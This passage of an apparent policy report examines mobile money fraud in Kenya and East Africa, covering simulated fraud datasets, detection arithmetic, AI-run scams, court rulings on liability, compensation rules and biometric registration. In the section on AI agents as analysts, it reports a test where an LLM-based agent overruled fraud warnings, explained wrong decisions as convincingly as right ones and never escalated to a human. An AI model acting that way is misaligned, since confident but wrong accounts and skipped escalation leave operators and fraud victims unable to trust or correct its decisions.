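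PaySim also has a flaw that makes fraud too easy to find. According to *Explainable Fraud Detection with Deep Symbolic Classification* (2023), a model can reach exceptionally high accuracy just by checking whether the transaction amount equals the sender's starting balance. Real thieves may well empty a wallet, but honest customers may too, and a thief who knew about the check could evade it by leaving KSh 50 behind.

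Sharma found that including the sender's balances raised the model's average precision from 0.768 to 0.998. Average precision is 1 when a model ranks every fraud above every honest payment.

Even the lower score may be too high. Sharma kept the recipient's balances after finding no comparably strong link to fraud, but *Cost-sensitive random forest with adaptive threshold optimization for imbalanced financial fraud detection* leaves those out as well, because PaySim cancels fraudulent transactions and so the balances don't change as they normally would.

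PaySim is also a poor test of the other methods. Most of its senders appear only once, so a detector usually has no earlier payments from the same sender to compare a new one with. It also generates transactions independently across accounts, as *AMLgentex* (2025) notes, so it lacks realistic networks, which is why Sharma had to plant fraud rings.

### MoMTSim

Researchers at Makerere University in Kampala built a newer simulator, MoMTSim, using parameters from real mobile money data. *A labeled synthetic mobile money transaction dataset* (Azamuke, Katarahweire and Bainomugisha, 2025) describes two datasets it generated. MoMTSim covers more kinds of fraud than PaySim, including SIM swaps, stolen phones, repeated refund requests and wallets opened with someone else's details. Like PaySim, it does not simulate customers who send money because they believe a fraudulent caller.

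Fraud is far too common in both datasets. It makes up 10.2% of transactions in one and 52.8% in the other, partly because the simulations had one fraudster for every three customers. The same detector looks completely different at these rates:

| Data | Share of transactions that are fraudulent | Alarms that are right, if the detector catches 94% and wrongly flags 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed live service | 0.01% | 0.9% |
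| PaySim | 0.13% | 11% |
| MoMTSim, smaller dataset | 10.2% | 91% |
| MoMTSim, larger dataset | 52.8% | 99% |

A report that 99% of alarms were right on the larger dataset would be accurate, but an operator couldn't use the detector.

The two datasets also differ in ways that are hard to explain. The average deposit is about 140,000 units in the smaller one and 12 million in the larger, so they can't both resemble the same real service. Azamuke and colleagues found that the distributions in MoMTSim's output were similar to those in real data, but they didn't test whether models trained on these datasets detect real fraud.

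In *3 Reasons African Mobile Money Programs Have a $1.7 Trillion AI Problem*, Vota (2026) says that the MoMTSim team had to simulate data because Ugandan operators refused to share real transactions. The dataset paper doesn't make this claim. *Differentially private synthetic data generation for mobile money fraud detection*, a Makerere thesis, reports that the researchers calibrated MoMTSim with totals from real transactions.

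Newer simulators cover more of what happens after an alarm. *PixSim* (2026) models Brazil's instant payment system with about a million accounts, including money mule accounts, and limits how many cases analysts can handle. In a smaller run, its monthly transaction count and value came within 1% of the central bank's figures, but 36% of the simulated payments were under 20 reais, compared with 26% in reality.

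Simulated transactions can match real totals without containing realistic fraud. The simulator's designers specify how fraudsters behave, and a model can do well by learning those rules. The labels are also perfect, while a real operator may learn about a theft months later or never. Simulated data can show that software runs and that one method beats another on a known pattern, but measuring how much fraud the software would catch at M-PESA requires live data.

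### How AI-run fraud strains detection

In authorised fraud, the payment comes from the customer's own phone and SIM, with the correct PIN. A payment of KSh 1,500 to a scammer can match a payment to a new landlord in every detail the operator records. Fraud is already moving from breaking into systems to manipulating people, according to global findings from Visa reported by allAfrica. AI agents could speed up this shift because they reduce the work needed to persuade people.

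AI agents can also make each scam look different, changing the story, amount and timing for each victim at almost no cost. A person working from one script tends to ask every victim for the same amount with the same story, and detectors are good at finding repetition. Such variation also affects filters for scam texts. *Machine Learning-Based Detection of Mobile Money Scan Messages in Ghana* compares three standard methods of recognising these texts, all of which learn from past examples.

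Past cases can mislead a model. If victims never report nine in ten scam payments, those payments stay in the records as legitimate, and the model learns to treat similar ones as normal. Conversely, an honest customer who gives up after a payment is blocked may stay in the records as a fraudster. Both errors get worse when fraud changes, because confirmed cases can arrive months late.

A large increase in fraud would make alarms more reliable. If fraud rose tenfold to 1 transaction in 1,000, 90% of alarms from the detector with a 0.01% false-alarm rate would be correct, instead of 48%. But M-PESA would have to handle about 120,000 correct alarms a day instead of 12,000. Missed frauds would also rise tenfold, from about 760 a day to 7,600.

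AI-run fraud is easier to detect in the wallets that receive the money. In the earlier example, 500 people a day paid a gang $40 each, and six wallets could hold the takings. Each wallet would receive about 83 payments from strangers in a day, which a link-based check should flag. To keep every wallet below six payments, the gang would need 100 wallets a day. AI agents can plan how to split the payments, but the gang still has to obtain the wallets.

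### AI agents as analysts

Operators could also use AI agents to review alarms, which would ease the shortage of analysts. Sharma tested one on 60 uncertain cases, half of them fraudulent. The agent was built on Llama 3.3 70B and could look up the transaction, the learned model's score, links to other accounts and similar past cases.

The AI agent got 39 cases right, while treating every score of at least 0.5 as fraud got 43 right. The two methods disagreed on eight cases, and the AI agent was wrong in six of them. Each time, it overruled a fraud warning because the payment resembled a past honest one. It gave a coherent explanation whether or not it was right. It could have passed cases to a person but never did.

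Four cases out of 60 is too small a difference to show that AI agents are worse than a simple threshold, and current models are much stronger than Llama 3.3. But the test does show that operators should judge an AI agent by comparing its decisions with known outcomes, not by its explanations.

### Signals from calls and SIM cards

Many mobile money operators also run the phone network, which gives them an advantage over most banks in detecting fraud. Without listening to the call, they can see that a customer is on the phone with an unfamiliar number while she is making a payment. This works on even the cheapest phones, but not for calls over WhatsApp.

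One such signal is rarely enough, but several together can be. Each signal changes the odds of fraud like this:

new odds = old odds × (share of scam payments with the signal ÷ share of honest payments with it)

The shares below are invented for illustration, and the calculation assumes that the signals are independent.

| Signal, added in order | Scam payments with it | Honest payments with it | Chance that the payment is fraud |
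|---|---|---|---|
| No signal yet | – | – | 0.01% |
| Customer is on a call with an unfamiliar number | 60% | 0.5% | 1.2% |
| First payment to this recipient | 90% | 10% | 10% |
| Recipient's wallet is less than a week old | 30% | 0.5% | 87% |

If a payment showed all three signals, the operator could block it with some confidence. But only 16% of scam payments would show all three (60% × 90% × 30%), so waiting for all of them would miss most scams. In practice, the signals also overlap, since people often phone a new seller while paying, so the true chance of fraud would be lower than the table suggests.

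Operators are starting to share more network data with other companies. Vota reports that MTN and Airtel are adopting the GSMA's Open Gateway, a standard way to share this data. Techweez reports that Safaricom's developer platform now offers tools for fraud detection and identity checks. There is little public evidence on how well call signals work against mobile money scams.

### Delays and shared data

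An operator that sees a 10% chance that a payment is fraudulent can delay it instead of blocking it. About nine honest customers then wait for every victim the delay protects. An hour's wait is tolerable for a deposit on a plot of land but not for a bus fare, so delays make most sense for large first payments to new recipients.

The wait gives the victim time to call a relative and the operator time to learn more. If another victim complains about the same wallet within the hour, the operator can cancel every payment still waiting to reach it. An AI agent could call the victim again and tell her to expect the wait, so the operator should explain in the on-screen warning why the payment is on hold.

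Sharing data would help operators follow money that crosses networks. A wallet that receives three suspicious payments from MTN customers and three from Airtel customers may look harmless to each company. One approach is federated learning, in which each company trains a model on its own records and shares what the model has learned but not the transactions. Nahimana and Gaba consider this approach attractive for Rwanda but say few African regulators have the systems it requires.

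*AMLgentex* describes a similar effort called Project Aurora, in which the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation owned by central banks, tested privacy-preserving ways to detect money laundering. The project used two months of synthetic transactions from 29 financial institutions in six countries.

### Honest customers who get blocked

Even a low false-alarm rate affects many people. M-PESA customers make about 1,100 transactions a year on average. If the operator wrongly flags 0.01% of honest transactions, and each has the same independent chance of being flagged, a customer with average use has about a 10% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Across M-PESA, the same rate would produce about 4.6 million false alarms a year.

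Vota argues that fraud-detection models learn mostly from frequent users, who are more often urban and male, so a rural woman who has just started using mobile money may look suspicious. Her payments are irregular and vary in size, and her phone may be new to the system. He acknowledges that he can't show this is happening, because the data to test it aren't public.

Customers who rely on USSD also produce fewer signals, because a text menu reveals much less than an app, which can report details about the phone and how its owner uses it. Vota cites Smile ID's finding that signals from software inside mobile apps flagged 90% of the fraud it blocked in 2025. Smile ID checks identities, so its figure may not apply to payments. Operators still know a USSD customer's SIM, handset and approximate location, so they have more information than an outside company does.

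The effect of false alarms on a customer depends on how often she pays as well as on the false-alarm rate. Suppose a woman makes 50 payments a year and the operator wrongly flags 0.1% of them, ten times the average rate. She has about a 5% chance of a false alarm in a year, half that of the typical customer. But each of her payments is ten times as likely to fail, and one of them may be a clinic bill. An operator that published only the number of alarms per customer would not reveal this higher failure rate.

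Vota found no published audit of any major African mobile money service that breaks down false alarms by gender, location or frequency of use. The Central Bank of Kenya's *Survey on Artificial Intelligence in the Banking Sector* has sections on making models auditable and on reducing bias, but it covers what institutions do and does not audit their results.

An outside team could do a basic audit without operators publishing anyone's transactions. The team could contact a random sample of customers whose payments the system had blocked, find out how many were honest, and compare the results for USSD and app users, women and men, and new and established customers. It would also need to sample payments that the system had allowed, because those would include the scams that no customer reported.

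## Central bank rules, liability and recovery of stolen money

When the operator's checks fail to catch a theft, the victim can recover her money only if someone stops the thief from withdrawing it or a company has to compensate her. In Kenya, her chances depend on central bank rules, criminal law and court judgments, several of them from 2026. Uganda, Tanzania, Rwanda and Ethiopia have their own regulators and courts, so customers there can't assume that Kenyan rulings protect them.

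### What Kenya requires of operators

The Central Bank of Kenya's *Guideline on Cybersecurity for Payment Service Providers (PSPs)* (2019) covers independent testing, staff training and incident reporting. Services such as M-PESA must report a critical attack within two hours, while smaller payment companies have 24 hours, according to Business Today's *Banks required to report critical cyber attacks within 2 hours*. Regulated companies must also report incidents to the central bank's cybersecurity operations centre under separate regulations from 2024 (Radio Generation's *CBK unveils cybersecurity operations centre to safeguard banking sector*).

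These deadlines suit a break-in like the one at Pegasus. They probably do little about a prize scam, in which nobody attacks the operator's computers. A thousand customers could each send KSh 3,000 to a fraudster without triggering the operator's two-hour reporting deadline.

*The Financial Consumer Protection Framework for Kenya (Draft)* (Central Bank of Kenya, 2026), a newer proposal from seven Kenyan regulators, deals with scams directly and covers wallets as well as bank accounts. It would require each company to have reasonable controls against fraud, monitor trends, warn customers about scams it discovers and tell victims what help is available.

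The fraud provisions do not require anyone to refund victims, and they set no measurable target. A regulator could add a target by requiring operators to publish how many people a fraudulent line contacts before the operator blocks it. In the earlier cost example, whether AI-run fraud made a profit depended on that number.

### Guidance on AI

Kenya's Office of the Data Protection Commissioner issued a *Guidance Note on Artificial Intelligence* in July 2026. According to Business Today, the central bank has been preparing its own guidance note for financial companies, after 93% of the institutions it surveyed asked for one. They wanted clarity on governance, risk management and incident reporting.

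Guidance of this kind governs how banks and operators use AI, for example in deciding which payments to block. It can't restrain fraudsters, but it could improve data on fraud that uses AI. The 2019 guideline already includes forms for reporting incidents immediately and every quarter. If the central bank added a question about whether AI was involved and how the company knew, Kenya would start to collect data that none of its fraud statistics now provide. Asking how the company knew matters more, because otherwise companies would report guesses.

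| Kenyan rule | Status | Effect on fraud | Mentions AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity guideline for payment companies | Issued in 2019 | Requires testing and reports of attacks | Predates generative AI |
| Amended cybercrime law | In force since November 2025, apart from two provisions struck down in 2026 | Extends the phishing offence to calls and emails | No |
| Consumer protection framework | Draft of March 2026 | Would require fraud controls and help with mistaken payments | Not in its fraud provisions |
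| Data protection commissioner's AI guidance | Issued in July 2026 | Applies to AI generally | Yes |
| Central bank's AI guidance | Announced as in preparation | Would apply to financial companies that use AI | Yes |
| Compensation rules for digital fraud | Planned for the end of 2026 | Would set out when victims get compensation | Not announced |

### The SIM-swap offence that Parliament dropped

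As published, *The Computer Misuse and Cybercrimes (Amendment) Act, 2025* (Parliament of Kenya, 2025) has no section making SIM swapping a specific crime, though many Kenyans have read that it has one. allAfrica's *Kenya's Revised Computer Misuse and Cybercrime Act*, for example, lists a new section 42A against SIM swapping.

The offence was in the original bill as section 42A, and the National Assembly of Kenya's *Report on the Consideration of the Computer Misuse and Cybercrimes (Amendment) Bill* (2025) shows why it was removed. The communications ministry and an alliance of residents' associations both asked the committee to delete it, arguing that SIM cards already fell under communications law. The alliance added that two acts shouldn't regulate the same offence. The committee's amendments refer to the clause as deleted. Journalists who reported section 42A had apparently worked from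 the original bill.

Losing the new offence may not matter much. Citizen Digital's *What is in the Computer Misuse and Cybercrime (Amendment) Bill, 2024* gives the maximum penalty as a KSh 200,000 fine, two years in prison, or both. That fine is less than 5% of what thieves took from Mercy Kariuki, the Diamond Trust Bank customer. Prosecutors could also act without it. Before the amendment took effect, Dennis Musyimi pleaded guilty to fraudulently obtaining a police officer's SIM.

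Two changes that did become law are more useful against phone fraud. The definition of identity theft now includes using someone else's SIM card, password or bank details. Phishing, which already covered messages and fake websites, now also covers emails and calls. But the phishing offence concerns tricking people into disclosing personal information, and a caller who claims to have sent money by mistake wants only money, so prosecutors would probably need a different fraud charge.

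The amendment doesn't mention AI, but it extends the definition of access to a computer system to include access by a person "through a program or a device". A court could read this as covering someone who sends an AI agent to break into a system, which would make it harder for them to argue that the software acted alone.

In July 2026 the High Court struck down two other parts of the amendment. One let the government's cybercrime committee order websites blocked without going to court, and the other made it a crime to send messages "likely" to cause a suicide. According to ARTICLE 19's *Court Strikes Down Unconstitutional Provisions of Kenya's Cybercrimes Amendment Act* (2026), the court's reasons concerned free expression and vague wording. The rest of the amendment remains in force, according to Khusoko. Officials now need a court's approval to take down a fake Safaricom website under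 this law, which protects honest publishers but gives fraudsters more time.

### The first hours after a theft

Suppose a woman in Nakuru sends KSh 9,000 to a man who says he works for customer care, and realises ten minutes later that he lied. She forwards the payment message to Safaricom and asks for a reversal. A thief will refuse to return the money, so she needs Safaricom to hold it in his wallet while it investigates.

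If the victim also gave the fraudster her PIN, or her phone has lost service, he may still be taking money, so she must also get her own line, wallet and bank account blocked. Blocking her own accounts should need little proof. A hold on a stranger's wallet should need more, because it could leave an honest trader without his takings.

INTERPOL writes that African banks often can't freeze accounts without a court order, which can take weeks or months to get. That may be true of accounts that receive stolen money, but Family Bank, a Kenyan lender, admitted in court that it normally froze a customer's account as soon as the customer reported fraud.

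Police need records as well as a freeze on the stolen money. Phone companies often refuse to release SIM-swap logs without a court order, which INTERPOL says can take weeks. But Raymond Omollo, who chairs Kenya's cybercrime committee, has warned that thieves can turn stolen mobile money into virtual assets such as cryptocurrency almost instantly, according to Techweez's *Kenya Launches New 140-Page Guide to Help Police Fight Cybercrime* (2026).

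| Time since the payment | What the thief may have done | What the victim or police can do |
|---|---|---|
| Under a minute | Sent the money to another wallet | Ask for a reversal |
| About 10 minutes | Withdrawn cash at one shop | Ask the operator to hold whatever is left |
| An hour | Used ten people to withdraw KSh 10 million | Trace the money through wallets and banks |
| Weeks | Thrown away the SIM cards | Obtain SIM-swap logs under a court order |
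| A month | Moved on to other victims | Nothing under Safaricom's reversal terms, which now bar a claim |

Waiting for logs does less direct harm to recovery than the table might suggest, because logs can still help police identify who swapped a SIM weeks later if the company has kept them. A delay in freezing the money can't be made up in the same way. A sensible law would therefore let the operator hold disputed money at once, for a day or two, and require it to preserve the logs while police apply to a court for access.

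allAfrica's *Mobile Money Features in Half of Reported Fraud Cases* (2026) reports that Kenya's cybercrime committee wants faster ways to preserve evidence held by phone companies, and that 23 of the 102 cases the committee reviewed had some link to a SIM card or phone network. In 2025 the communications ministry proposed making companies keep internet addresses and records of user activity for at least three months, but Parliament did not include this in the amendment.

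People could also abuse quick holds by falsely reporting a rival shop's wallet as fraudulent, and an AI agent could file thousands of such reports. Holding only the disputed amount would limit the damage. If a report disputed KSh 9,000 in a wallet containing KSh 60,000, the owner could still spend the other KSh 51,000.

Some of the people affected would be unwitting money mules. INTERPOL cites a survey in which almost 77% of people in Africa who had encountered fraud knew about money muling, but only 12% understood its legal consequences. Operators should therefore tell the owner of a held wallet what has happened and how to challenge the hold. A warning that passing on the money may be a crime could also persuade a hesitant mule not to move it.

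### How much victims recover

There is little public evidence on how often mobile money victims recover anything. The central bank reports that banks saved about 19% of the money at risk in 2024, but this includes thefts the banks stopped before any customer lost money, so it is not a recovery rate.

Lucy Kiarie's case shows how a bank customer can recover stolen money. *Why Family Bank Lost Its Appeal on Kshs 720,000 Mobile Banking Fraud*, published by Kenya's consumer federation, COFEK, describes how thieves took KSh 720,000 from her account over four days in February 2022. Police recovered KSh 40,000, or about 6%. Family Bank refunded KSh 150,000 after she sued, and a court awarded her a further KSh 350,000 plus interest and costs. The three sums add up to three-quarters of her loss, and nearly all of that money came from the bank.

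One case isn't enough to estimate a typical recovery rate, but it fits what is known about how quickly thieves withdraw money. Once they have the cash, victims usually have a better chance of being compensated than of recovering the stolen money.

### Police capacity

Africa's police forces lack the staff and equipment to pursue many small thefts. In INTERPOL's survey of 36 countries, 94% reported too few digital forensics tools and 72% reported slow exchange of data between agencies. Only 17% had a cybercrime unit of more than 100 people, and many units had fewer than ten.

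A unit of ten can't investigate thousands of KSh 3,000 thefts one at a time, but it could group complaints that name the same receiving wallet or handset. AI-run fraud might make this easier, because one gang's many victims would have paid into a limited number of wallets. Investigators can see these links only if victims report small losses and somebody combines the reports.

In September 2026, Kenya launched a 140-page guide for police and prosecutors on handling cybercrime cases from the first report to the courtroom. According to Techweez, it should help investigators preserve digital evidence. Better-prepared cases could lead to more convictions, but the guide doesn't give police more staff or make phone companies respond faster.

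Mobile money companies often blame the police for failing to stop fraud. Commsrisk's *Mobile Money Providers Have Low Opinion of Effectiveness of Law Enforcement* argues that the companies deserve more of the blame themselves. Eric Priezkalns, who wrote it and was once a risk manager at a national phone company, asks why police should spend money arresting young recruits to SIM-swap gangs if operators won't spend enough on checking who is asking for a SIM. Safaricom's results support him on this point. The company reported a 65% fall in fraudulent swaps after it tightened its own checks, and there is no comparable figure for any arrest campaign in the region. Police matter more for thefts that the operator can't anticipate, such as scams in which customers enter their own PINs.

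### Who bears the loss when someone else makes the payment

Under Safaricom's contract, customers bear most fraud losses. Kenyan courts have sometimes made companies bear part of the loss, usually because they failed to act on a warning.

| Customer | What happened | Who bore the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pennah Wanjiru | The court found that she gave her PIN to a caller before a SIM swap | She did |
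| M-Shwari customer | He lost his phone, and Safaricom didn't disable the SIM in time | He bore what went before he reported it, and Safaricom bore the rest |
| Mercy Kariuki | Thieves swapped her SIM and emptied her bank account, although she had reported the swap | Safaricom about 60%, Diamond Trust Bank about 40% |
| Lucy Kiarie | Family Bank didn't freeze her account after she reported fraud | The bank paid part of it |

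In the second case, thieves took about KSh 750,000 through M-PESA and M-Shwari, a savings and loan service linked to it. Safaricom had to pay about KSh 453,000, and the customer bore about KSh 293,000, according to a post on KICTANet's mailing list. According to Nation, the judge found no evidence that the customer had revealed his PIN. He still lost the money taken before he reported the theft, so even a careful customer can lose money stolen before he notices.

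In Kariuki's case, Diamond Trust Bank argued that someone had entered her correct PIN for every transfer and that no transfer broke its daily limit. The judge, Asenath Ongeri, said a bank "cannot hide behind a customer's PIN" when transactions are glaringly unusual, TechCabal reports. The thieves had sent money in quick succession to people and numbers with no connection to Kariuki. The judge also rejected Safaricom's argument that the SIM swap and the withdrawals were separate events. The magistrate who first heard the case had already split the liability in March 2024, according to Sakwa, and both companies appealed.

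Wanjiru's SIM swap also went through Safaricom's system, via a cash agent, yet she recovered nothing. The main difference is that the judge in her case found she had disclosed her PIN (Kamau). Both are High Court judgments, so neither overrules the other. If a customer gave her PIN to a convincing AI caller and then had her SIM swapped, she could cite the failed identity check, while Safaricom would cite the Wanjiru judgment.

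Kiarie won even though no one established how the thieves got her PIN. The trial court held Family Bank liable only for its failures after she complained. The thieves had used a mobile app, which helped her case because she said she had only ever used USSD. An operator's logs can also help a customer when the operator withholds them. Family Bank had traced the money internally but didn't produce its report in court, so the judges were entitled to assume that the report would have hurt its case.

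Customers have less protection when thieves use their identities to borrow money. In *Wachira v Safaricom Company Limited* (2024), a man said in the High Court of Kenya that someone had registered a phone number under his ID card and borrowed on it, which damaged his credit record. The court held that unauthorised borrowing through a number doesn't automatically make the phone company liable. The owners of the ID numbers in the Fuliza fraud could face the same difficulty.

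However, a company can't necessarily escape liability by blaming a corrupt employee. Techweez (2026) describes a ruling on a Safaricom data breach in which the court held that an employee could misuse customers' data only because the company's systems allowed it, and that Safaricom could not delegate its duty to protect the data. The case concerned privacy, but a victim could try a similar argument when an insider sells a SIM swap. Chambers' *Fintech 2026* lists inadequate security among the grounds on which a Kenyan fintech company may be liable for customers' losses.

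These judgments help most people only indirectly. Wanjiru sued over KSh 21,000, waited eight years for the final ruling and had to pay Safaricom's costs. Kariuki and Kiarie each waited more than four years. Someone who has lost KSh 4,000 would be unwise to sue, so companies can safely ignore most people who lose small sums unless a regulator steps in.

### Who bears the loss when the victim pays

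None of those customers made the disputed payments themselves. A victim of authorised fraud has a weaker legal position because she makes the payment herself, and Safaricom's contract treats it as valid and final.

Ongeri's reasoning might help a victim who suddenly sends her life savings to five strangers, because the operator could have noticed. It would help much less if she sent KSh 9,000 to a new number at midday. If courts ask whether a payment looked unusual, their test will miss the same ordinary-looking payments that fraud-detection software misses, and AI agents can exploit this by asking each victim for an ordinary amount.

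Under the draft consumer framework, by contrast, if a customer says she made a payment by mistake, her provider would have to help reverse it promptly, including by contacting the recipient's provider. A provider that thought the payment was correct would have to prove it. This would be a large improvement for someone who mistyped a digit, but it's unclear whether it would help someone who meant to pay the recipient because he had lied to her.

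Under the draft, a dissatisfied customer could also take her complaint to a regulator. That would be far more practical than a lawsuit over a few thousand shillings.

The central bank has called the lack of a clear route to redress a critical gap, and it planned to issue compensation guidelines for victims of digital fraud by the end of 2026, according to Radio Generation's *CBK sets timeline for digital fraud compensation rules*. How useful the guidelines are will depend largely on whether they cover payments that victims made themselves. If they covered only account takeover, they would exclude the scams that AI agents are best suited to run.

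### The case for and against compulsory refunds

Since October 2024, the United Kingdom has required payment companies to reimburse most people who are tricked into sending a bank transfer (authorised fraud), up to £85,000 per claim. Companies can refuse to reimburse a customer who took part in the fraud or was grossly negligent. The sender's and the recipient's companies split the cost, which gives the recipient's company a reason to look for money mules among its own customers.

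Since December 2024, Singapore has had a narrower rule for certain phishing losses, which excludes payments that victims authorised. A bank that neglected its duties pays first. If the bank met its duties but the phone company didn't, the phone company pays. If both met them, the customer bears the loss. The rule resembles the Kenyan court's decision for Kariuki, except that customers in Singapore know the companies' duties in advance and don't have to wait four years.

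Operators would probably take authorised fraud more seriously if they had to refund victims. Under the present contract, the victim bears the whole loss. Yet the operator can see when forty strangers have paid a new wallet in one morning, which the victim cannot, and it can delay the next payment. As AI callers become more convincing, it also becomes less reasonable to expect victims to detect them.

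The cost of refunds looks manageable as a share of payments. At the earlier rough estimate of KSh 30 lost per KSh 100,000 transacted, refunding all losses would cost KSh 0.45 on a transfer of KSh 1,500, for which Safaricom charges KSh 23. But the yearly total of KSh 12.5 billion would be about an eighth of Safaricom's profit, and the company would try to recover it by raising customers' fees.

Refunds could also make operators too cautious. An operator that must refund a scam payment in full loses money on average whenever:

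chance of fraud × amount sent > fee earned

For that KSh 1,500 transfer, the limit is 23 ÷ 1,500, or about 1.5%. An operator that cared only about profit would block every such payment with a 2% chance of fraud, although 98 in 100 would be honest. Splitting the refund with the recipient's company would raise the limit to about 3%. Regulators who introduce refunds would therefore need to watch for honest payments that are blocked as closely as they watch for fraud, or the poorest customers could find that their payments fail.

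False claims are another problem. Family Bank told the court that customers could arrange withdrawals with accomplices and then report fraud. This needs only a friend with a wallet, and an AI agent could write thousands of plausible claims, each with its own story. If all of the estimated 3.1 million yearly victims in Kenya filed claims, and each claim took 20 minutes to check, operators would need about 690 people to do the checking, assuming six hours of it a day and 250 working days a year.

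Critics of refunds also argue that customers would become careless. This is probably less of a worry for people with small balances, who would still lose the use of their money while waiting for a refund they might not get.

The British experience shows that compulsory refunds can return most of the money in eligible claims to victims, but not how many false claims M-PESA would receive or how many payments it would block, because British bank transfers are usually much larger and British customers have passed different identity checks. Kenya could find out at limited cost by starting with cases in which the operator ignored an earlier complaint about the receiving wallet, since the operator's own records would settle most of those claims. This would extend the principle in Kiarie's case to cover the thief's account as well as the victim's.

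### Sharing data without sharing everything

The woman in Nakuru may have a bank account and a Safaricom wallet, and be robbed by a thief who uses Airtel. INTERPOL calls the lack of real-time data sharing between banks, phone companies and police a dangerous blind spot. Agreements to cooperate exist, but mobile money companies haven't connected their fraud alerts to police systems.

Companies often need to share only a few facts to act on fraud. To stop a payment, Airtel needs to know the receiving wallet's number, the amount, the time and that someone has complained. It doesn't need the victim's other payments, her location or a recording of her call. A bank checking whether a SIM has changed within 72 hours needs only a yes or no. Companies could exchange facts like these within seconds, while police would still need a court's permission for call records and full transaction histories.

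A shared list of suspicious wallets can also harm honest people, because someone listed by mistake would come under suspicion at every company that uses the list. Entries should therefore expire unless a company confirms them, and wallet owners should be able to see and correct their own entries.

In August 2025 Nigeria's central bank ordered payment companies to geotag their terminals, so that each machine's location is on record. The records could help investigators find the shop where a mule withdrew money, or spot a terminal that has moved to another city. The records don't identify a mule who used a borrowed ID card. The benefit would probably be smaller in East Africa, because most cash agents there use a phone, and an operator that runs the phone network already knows roughly where that phone is.

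### Biometric registration and privacy

Governments could also collect more fingerprints and face scans when people register SIM cards. The argument is that an AI agent can invent a name and a face but can't provide a fingerprint in person. INTERPOL says Nigeria significantly reduced fraud in 2024 by linking phone numbers to national identity records.

The evidence for that claim is weak. INTERPOL cites a newspaper article whose headline says the policy removed 59.7 million phone lines, but that figure doesn't measure fraud. Many of the lines may have belonged to honest people who hadn't completed the paperwork. INTERPOL also writes that fraud hotspots then moved to Cameroon, Mali and Tanzania, where criminals exploited gaps in identity checks. Yet in the same report it credits stricter SIM registration with a 19% fall in fraud attempts in Tanzania. Both could be true, because they rely on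 different sources and measures, but together they give little reason to expect a large and lasting fall in fraud.

Biometric registration also doesn't stop a dishonest cash agent from using a customer's real fingerprint to register extra phone lines, as described earlier. The customer may then have to explain to the police why a thief's number is in her name.

The privacy objection is strongest for biometric data. A customer can change a stolen PIN but not a stolen fingerprint. Safaricom has already lost control of customers' data through an employee, and the court blamed the company's weak oversight and security. A larger store of biometric data would be worth more to a corrupt insider or to an AI agent that broke in. It could also let a government track people who have done nothing wrong.

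Checking a fingerprint when someone replaces a SIM is easier to justify than collecting more data from everyone, because it protects the person who gives the fingerprint at the moment when a thief would otherwise take her number. Where a national registry already holds the print, the operator could send the new scan there and receive a yes or no, without keeping a copy. People whose fingerprints scan badly, such as some manual workers and older people, would need another way to prove their identity, and fraudsters would look for weaknesses in it.
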